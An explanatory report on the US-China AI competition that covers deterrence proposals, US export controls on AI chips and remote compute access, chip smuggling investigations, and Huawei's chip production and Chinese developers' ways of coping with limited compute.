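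Sabotage could begin with spying on a rival's training runs. Insiders or hackers could then quietly damage the training process, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If this failed, a state might openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, fire missiles at the site, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that defence against all this is impractical. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers might still get in. They conclude that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, but that it needs maintenance. They want governments to make clear how they would respond to different provocations, stop chip smuggling and build large data centres far from cities. They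 also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services.

The proposal depends on frontier training staying in large clusters that rivals can find, which may not last as algorithms become more efficient. Deciding when to attack would also be difficult. Under mutual assured destruction, a state responds to a nuclear strike, which is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas under MAIM it would have to act before superintelligence existed, using uncertain estimates of a rival's progress. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that seemed harmless, especially while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast, but that might leave little time to act.

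Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that better security and AI-assisted surveillance may make covert sabotage impossible. If projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, they argue, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues regard such strikes as a last resort that states would probably never need.

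A conflict between the United States and China could draw in other countries. Abu Dhabi, for example, plans a five-gigawatt AI campus that will host several American hyperscalers. If companies trained frontier models there, the site could become a target.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests an approach that depends less on stopping a rival. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, however the path to AGI turns out.

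### One race or two?

The arms-race metaphor may be especially unhelpful for countries other than the United States and China. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, argues that the metaphor confuses companies with countries. Leading AI companies compete for market share, so one company's gain is often another's loss. But AI, like electricity, can help many countries' economies grow at once.

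According to the essay, a government that accepts the arms race metaphor is likely to see its main decision as choosing a side. The essay recommends that it instead work out which foreign components, data and services its economy depends on, where its own strengths are, and how public purchasing could support them. It criticises Britain for choosing AI as a growth sector while signalling weaker enforcement of competition law against the dominant technology companies, because weaker enforcement could keep British newcomers out of the market.

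Governments can make such mistakes without believing in an arms race, and the essay does not show that the metaphor caused them. Its argument is also strongest if AI remains mainly an economic technology. The essay dismisses predictions of superintelligence within a year as fanciful. If AI soon gave its owners a large military advantage, middle-sized states would have to consider alliances and protection as well as growth.

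Späth accepts that the United States and China are in a race, and argues that coming second in it is a strategic loss that grows over time. He thinks other states are in a different race, over the terms on which they depend on foreign technology. None of them can control every layer of AI, but most don't need to. They can adapt open-weight models, which Späth says catch up with the frontier in three to six months, for purposes such as logistics, military targeting and public services. How much compute a state needs depends on what it wants to do with AI, so he recommends that states decide this before planning any data centres.

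Späth's two claims are in some tension, because if open models catch up within months, China should not lose much by coming second either. The Lowy Institute commentator expects Chinese developers to follow closely behind any American breakthrough, so the United States would gain a lasting advantage only if its lead were decisive immediately. Both claims can hold if a few months' lead matters a great deal in a military contest between great powers but very little for most other uses of AI.

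Späth also warns that the pattern of catching up may not last. If leading companies found a way to prevent distillation, states that relied on open models could fall behind. More capable models may also need more compute to run, so a state that needs only a modest amount today may need much more later.

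## How does the United States restrict access to chips and models?

The United States controls AI chips mainly through export licences. A company that wants to send a listed chip to certain countries or customers must apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. Chip designers and Chinese buyers have since found several legal ways around these controls, and BIS has rewritten the rules to close the gaps. It has also deliberately loosened some rules, and at least one of the gaps it opened was unintended.

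US law can apply to chips that never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule gives BIS authority over foreign goods made with certain American technology, and TSMC's plants in Taiwan use American software and machines. A Taiwanese exporter may therefore need a US licence to ship chips to Malaysia, and a Malaysian company may need one to transfer them to another company in Malaysia.

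### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure in the rules is total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from appearing more powerful just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers.

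Like the H100-equivalent, TPP doesn't measure a chip's memory or its links to other chips, so some of the rules limit those separately.

### The first gaps, 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence for China only if it scored at least 4,800 on the scale now called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's peak speed but slower connections to other chips, so the company could sell it in China without a licence.

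A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by requiring a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of its connection speed. The rule also took account of a chip's performance relative to its area, because buyers could otherwise get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of only about 2,400 but is useful for inference because its memory is fast. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then let sales resume later that year.

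The 2023 rule also dealt with buyers outside China. Under the original controls, a Chinese company could buy the chips through a subsidiary in another country. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. This group consists of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore faces the same requirement as its parent in Shanghai.

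### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended chip licensing to the whole world. This regulation, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the favoured group included Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of Western Europe. It left out Switzerland, as well as Austria, Poland and Portugal, whose exclusion would have divided the European Union's single market.

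For some transactions, even buyers in the favoured group had to promise not to transfer the chips to a country outside the group or give anyone in such a country access to them through the cloud. If an order exceeded 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), BIS had to receive this promise before the first shipment. Most countries outside both the favoured group and the arms-embargo list were each limited to 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies.

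Nvidia argued that the AI Diffusion Rule would weaken American companies without making the United States safer. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Morrison Foerster. The replacement took 18 months, during which the rule stayed in the regulations and companies tried to work out which parts still applied.

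### Selling the H200 to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the controls, giving companies a reasonable chance of approval when they apply to sell the Nvidia H200 and similar chips in China. BIS had previously reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it expected to refuse them. Since 15 January 2026, it has considered them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

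| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limits are just above the specifications of the MI325X, which BIS names as an example alongside the H200. They exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

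Several conditions protect American customers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay their orders or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also cannot exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. That would equal nearly half of Chinese companies' recorded holdings at the end of 2025.

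Other conditions concern security. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must check each shipment before it leaves the country, but can do so by testing a sample of the chips. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS expected the change to add only about 100 applications a year.

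The new policy covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. On paper, it therefore became easier for Chinese companies to buy these chips for use in China than abroad.

Even when the United States permits a chip's sale to China, the chip may not be sold there. Nvidia has halted sales in China of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20.

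### The accidental gap of 2025

The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had meanwhile cast doubt on the 2023 controls. The rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad to a different part of the regulations and made it part of a new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could not be sure the older one still applied.

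On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. BIS reasoned that this requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never affected it. Its January rule supports this reading, because it explicitly kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies abroad. But the confusion had lasted a year, and it is unclear how many chips exporters sent to these companies in that time, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

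The guidance did little about chips that had already arrived. "Bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using and servicing them until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, noted that BIS did not define "bona fide operators".

### The remote-access rule

All these rules dealt with the supply of chips, but a Chinese company could still rent chips that somebody else owned. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014.

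Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or another country on the arms-embargo list. The requirement applies to the export of the chips, and BIS did not redefine cloud computing as an export. Under US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding questions.

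The licence requirement still applies to the chips after the first sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips to serve local customers and later starts renting a large number of them to a Chinese company, its operator needs a licence for the change. An operator needs this licence even if it had no part in the original sale. US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here.

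#### The threshold

BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP in total. At about 15,800 TPP each, some 760 H100s reach it:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

About 330 B200s would also be enough. At their launch price, 760 H100s would have cost about $26 million, and they would draw roughly one megawatt, not counting cooling.

A cluster of 760 H100s is far too small to train a frontier model. At 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the chips would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. But BIS wants to control the running of advanced models as well as their training. If one copy of a model took eight chips, 760 chips could run 95 copies at once.

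When applying the threshold, BIS adds together the compute in "linked data centres", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Operators therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing work between such sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the compute they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

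This wording may still leave a gap. A Chinese company might be able to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres without any of them reaching the threshold. The chips would be of little use for a large training run, because they would have to exchange data constantly, but they could support a lot of inference.

#### Deadlines and exemptions

Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of new chips. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright.

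The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption could cover a lot of compute. It may also be hard to police, because a customer could use the same chips to train a language model, and the operator would have to notice. Morrison Foerster also considers it unclear how the exemption fits with the 90-day deadline.

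#### Licences for five more countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there are more likely to end up somewhere else. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

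Companies headquartered in the United States, and subsidiaries of American parents, do not need this licence if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). American companies must still follow the limits on serving Chinese customers.

The rule also affects companies that design their own chips. When a manufacturer such as TSMC makes an advanced processor for an outside designer, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to show this for designers from countries that need a licence. A chip company in Singapore or Brazil may therefore find it harder to have its designs made in Taiwan.

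BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had created a worldwide licensing system, and restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

A licensing system relies on buyers to tell the truth about who will use the chips and where. Smugglers can buy chips through a company in a country with looser rules, lie about the final user, and then send them on to China. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this happens on a large scale.

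The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). At the H100's launch price, $12 billion would buy about 350,000 chips, but the true number depends on which chips Megaspeed bought and how much it spent on other equipment.

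*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that US officials noticed suspicious activity involving Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, in 2024. In February 2025, Singapore opened a separate investigation into possible false declarations connected with server purchases. Singapore says its investigation of Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, is unrelated to espionage. In May 2025, US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. US officials later inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Huang, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Huang left the company in August 2025.

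*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. About a week later, the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed that Megaspeed was under investigation. Both accounts could be true if the Commerce inquiry stalled before the Justice Department took over. *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes divisions within the Trump administration over the allegations.

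The remote-access rule came out in the same week as this confirmation, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

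Investigators suspect Megaspeed of physically moving chips to China, which already required a licence, so the limits on remote access would not have prevented it. The new licence requirements for Singapore and the four other countries are more relevant, because they let BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave. But an application can contain false information, and BIS still has to find out what happens to the chips after delivery, which would be easier if the chips reported their location.

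BIS also wants foreign governments to help with enforcement. It has threatened to impose import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system on countries that tolerate evasion. It can also add companies and individuals involved in evasion to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods, or temporarily ban exports to them.

### From chips to models

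The AI Diffusion Rule also contained the first US export control on model weights. It would have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). BIS never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

Most foreign users of a closed model never receive its weights, because they use the model over the internet while it runs on the developer's servers. BIS has traditionally held that letting foreigners use software on an American server does not count as exporting it, as long as they cannot download it and do not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. A control on weights would therefore have done little to restrict this kind of access.

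In June 2026, foreign users temporarily lost access to two leading American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. The episode showed that restrictions could apply to finished models as well as the chips that run them.

A cut-off like this works much faster than a chip control, which leaves a country with the chips it already has. A company that relies on a hosted model loses the service at once, and its own chips are of little help unless it has another model to run on them. Open-weight models offer some protection because their developers cannot take back copies already downloaded, but they do not fully replace a frontier model for users who need abilities only it has.

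The two types of control also interact, because a country could build a national data centre with licensed Nvidia chips and still depend on an American company for the model.

### The government's reasons and the objections

BIS argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models for military and intelligence purposes. Its examples include developing weapons of mass destruction, conducting cyber-espionage, stealing algorithms and spreading disinformation. It calls the remote-access rule a "logical extension" of the existing controls. The rule has support in Congress. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, said that the rule closed "dangerous export control loopholes".

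The basic argument is sound, because it makes little difference whether a company owns or rents a cluster it could use to design weapons. But the argument is harder to reconcile with the January 2026 policy, under which a Chinese company may be able to buy H200s outright. One possible defence is that licensed sales to China come with limits on quantity, laboratory tests and lists of remote users, while BIS had no comparable oversight of rentals in third countries. Even so, approving those sales implies that the government does not consider every large Chinese cluster an unacceptable danger.

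Morrison Foerster expects major effects on a wide range of industries and identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres as important subjects for comment. The firm also calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers "contestable". Under BIS's interpretation, operators who believed that cloud rentals were lawful could face enforcement for what they did before November.

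BIS used its powers under a 2018 export control law to issue the rule without first asking for public comment, as Johnson explains. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, less than a month before the deadline for existing data centres. Many operators will therefore have to apply for licences or end contracts before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

### What the controls mean for third countries

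The exemption for American companies gives them an advantage in the five countries that now need licences. An American hyperscaler can bring chips into Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian cloud company has to apply and wait. Customers who need compute quickly have a reason to choose the American company. This suits the US government, but it makes sovereign compute harder to build there.

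Some data centres in Southeast Asia may also lose business, because operators that rent large clusters to Chinese developers must obtain licences or reduce what they provide. If many of these customers leave, the freed capacity might become cheaper for others, at least for a time.

The remote-access limits also apply in countries outside this group. A French or Indian cloud company with Chinese customers has to find out who ultimately owns them and how much compute they use. In effect, it has to help enforce US policy or risk losing its supply of chips. Its government may disagree with that policy but has little power to change it while no other chips match Nvidia's. The threat of import restrictions adds to the pressure because they could affect industries unrelated to AI.

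The new system is less restrictive for most countries than the AI Diffusion Rule would have been, because it has no worldwide tiers or national ceilings. It is also less predictable. Malaysia, for example, was assigned a ceiling in January 2025 that never took effect. It had no general licence requirement for most of 2025 and 2026, until the United States imposed one in November 2026 with almost no warning. A government planning a data centre today cannot know which rules will apply when it needs to replace the chips.

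## How does China compete with far less compute?

Chinese developers have usually trailed the best American models by less than a year, although only about a tenth of the world's AI compute is in China. They compete by using domestic chips, by buying, renting or smuggling foreign ones, and by building models that need less computing power.

### Making Ascend chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips make up roughly 80 percent of China's domestic production of AI compute. Huawei designs the chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of them.

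Export controls keep EUV lithography machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until then.

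Manufacturing defects do the most damage to large chips, and AI chips are very large. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working dies (the individual pieces of silicon) shrinks exponentially as their area grows. Suppose that 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips work, at 137 square millimetres each. The share for a die of area A would then be:

0.70^(A/137)

That gives about 18 percent for a die of 665 square millimetres and 35 percent for one of 400. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its successor, the 950, has two of about 400. Many of the larger dies came from TSMC, because Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo.

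Smaller dies made Huawei's new 950 chip weaker on paper than its 910C. The 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations as an H100, while Epoch AI rates the 910C at about three quarters of an H100. This comparison somewhat understates the 950, because it handles 8-bit numbers directly and the 910C does not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had pointed out the drop in performance in Huawei's published roadmap and suggested that it might be a sign of difficulties at SMIC.

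Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to mass-produce HBM. Huawei therefore sells the 950 in two versions. The 950PR has slower memory and suits the first stage of inference, when the chip processes a user's prompt and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. The 950DT has HBM and suits the second stage, when the chip repeatedly fetches the model's weights from memory to generate an answer.

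Epoch AI worked out Huawei's likely production for 2026 from its sources of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of these 1.5 million chips would contain Chinese HBM. The memory shortage is already pushing up prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for a 950DT card in September, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reports that Huawei has also shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad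 because demand in China exceeds supply. A middle-sized state that wants to avoid American licences therefore can't expect to buy Huawei's chips in large numbers soon.

### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the edge of the confidence intervals. If Huawei makes 80 percent of China's domestic compute and other Chinese designers make the rest, the country's total output would be a little under 5 percent of Nvidia's.

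The estimate for smuggled memory is highly speculative, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because it is based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But smuggled memory accounts for few of the 2026 chips, so even a large mistake there would not change the total much. H100-equivalents also probably overstate the computing power of Huawei's chips, because they ignore software. Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably deliver a smaller share of their theoretical speed.

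For later years, the forecast depends on how fast China can make memory. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei's share will fall from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese designers compete for it. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM, which would cost more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

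Under very optimistic assumptions about the growth of Chinese memory production, Huawei's output could reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents by 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. As memory becomes less scarce, the lower performance of each Huawei chip matters more. Nvidia's B300 already performs nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations as Huawei's 950, and the gap between the two companies' best chips could reach 17.5 times in 2027.

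Huawei's long-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits. It hopes to match the transistor density of a far more advanced manufacturing process by 2031, although the stacked chip would use more power and cost more. Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first and plans to release its first stacked Ascend in 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack denser layers in 2028. Huawei sped up its roadmap in September 2026, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) still forecasts that it will remain about four years behind until 2030.

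The forecast could be wrong if Chinese memory improves faster than expected. Sky News Arabia's *ذاكرة صينية بكثافة مضاعفة.. هواوي تستهدف عرش سامسونغ و"إس كي هاينكس* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Huawei was preparing to present its own HBM design, which might in theory outperform current South Korean products. Even with a good design, Huawei would still need to get millions of working stacks made.

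#### Why other measures look better for China

Huawei produces a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but chip counts overstate its computing power relative to Nvidia's, and so does memory bandwidth. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would ship only about 0.5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 but 1.4 percent as much bandwidth. In 2028, the figures would be about 1 percent and 3.2 percent. Bandwidth is a reasonable measure if a company mainly wants to run finished models, but a poor one if it wants to train them.

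The gap looks smaller in revenue than in compute because buyers in China pay more for each unit of compute. Epoch AI assumed prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. If all of each company's chips sold at those prices, Huawei's revenue in 2026 would be about 13 percent of Nvidia's. At the price Huawei was quoting in September, the same number of chips would bring in about 24 percent of Nvidia's revenue. These percentages are only illustrative, since half of Huawei's chips are the simpler 950PR.

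Share of the Chinese market can also be misleading. In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. When Nvidia leaves the market, Huawei's share rises even if Huawei makes no more chips, and Chinese customers have less compute in total. Huawei's 910C had sold out by August 2026, and Liang (2026) judged in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

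### The view from above Horinger

Satellite images offer a partial check on these estimates. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on and around each building to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the servers could use. One group of buildings had so few cooling towers that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Blurred fans and a plume of water vapour suggested which of the other buildings were running.

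Images cannot show what is inside the servers, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months for installation. They concluded that three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Together these equal 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

That is about 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI elsewhere gives Colossus 2 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would make the share closer to 5 percent. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The Chinese government could have a larger site that they missed, but it would need a lot of cooling equipment that would be visible from outside.

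Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Huawei campus has cost $6.4 billion so far and projects that it will have the computing power of 141,000 Nvidia H100 chips by early 2028. Its servers use about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, whereas the cluster of actual H100s that Amazon announced in 2023 would need about 1.25 kilowatts per chip.

### Getting more from weaker chips

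Huawei makes up for some of its chips' weakness by connecting more of them. Nvidia's current system links 72 chips so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384, and the company plans systems of 8,192 and later 15,488. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that Western analysts who compare single chips miss this strategy. That argument has some merit for inference, where a developer can spread a model's parts over many chips. In the largest systems, however, distant chips share connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published figures showing how much this slows them.

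Model design probably saves more compute than any of this. Many large Chinese models use a "mixture of experts", which divides the network into parts and activates only a few for each token. A common approximation for the operations needed to train such a model is:

6 × active parameters × training tokens

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, applies this to LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, and Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 10^25, operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for each token would have needed 33 times as many.

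Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 domestic chips without going back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham finds the claim plausible and estimates that the final run took about a month. Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how often chips failed. The finished model performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

#### DeepSeek V4

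A leading Chinese developer can already use domestic chips for some of its work. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said that it had optimised the model for China's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. That could mean pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, or only the shorter stages that follow.

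According to a transcript leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in a private meeting that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. Cunningham estimates that this fleet could process 3 to 5 trillion tokens a day with the full-size V4 Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if it mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash. Demand for DeepSeek's paid services was perhaps 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The Huawei chips could therefore plausibly run most of those services, as well as much of the later training, in which a model mainly generates and scores answers.

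The four-to-one ratio does not hold for pre-training. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about three times as fast as a 950DT in inference but eight to ten times as fast in large-scale training, where thousands of chips must do heavy arithmetic and constantly exchange results. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips.

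DeepSeek still plans to buy many more Huawei chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes plans for a site of about one gigawatt, which Huawei could not equip from existing stock. If Huawei delivers the order, that would be good evidence that it can produce chips at scale.

### Help from abroad

Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which can involve asking the stronger model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), senior fellow Chris McGuire says that the three leading American laboratories and the White House have all accused Chinese firms of doing this on a massive scale. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, often calls itself Claude. This suggests distillation but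 doesn't prove it, because text written by Claude is now common on the internet. McGuire adds that distillation replaces only part of training, and a developer still needs compute for the rest.

Much of that compute is foreign. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips supplied roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports a forecast that Chinese companies would have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents of foreign compute in 2026, more than Huawei's entire output that year, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, before Washington began requiring licences for large rentals of this kind.

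### Open weights, cheap power and the state

Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so other companies can run them on their own hardware. This lets a developer that is short of chips reach users it could not serve itself, and those companies may also find ways to make the model run faster. The developer gives up income in return, and China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Open-weight models can still depend on American technology. McGuire points out that K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and needs data-centre chips, almost all of which are American designs.

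China has many AI developers, who can learn from one another's published work. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders. Having so many developers makes China less dependent on any single company's success, but it also spreads scarce chips thinly, and a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them in one place.

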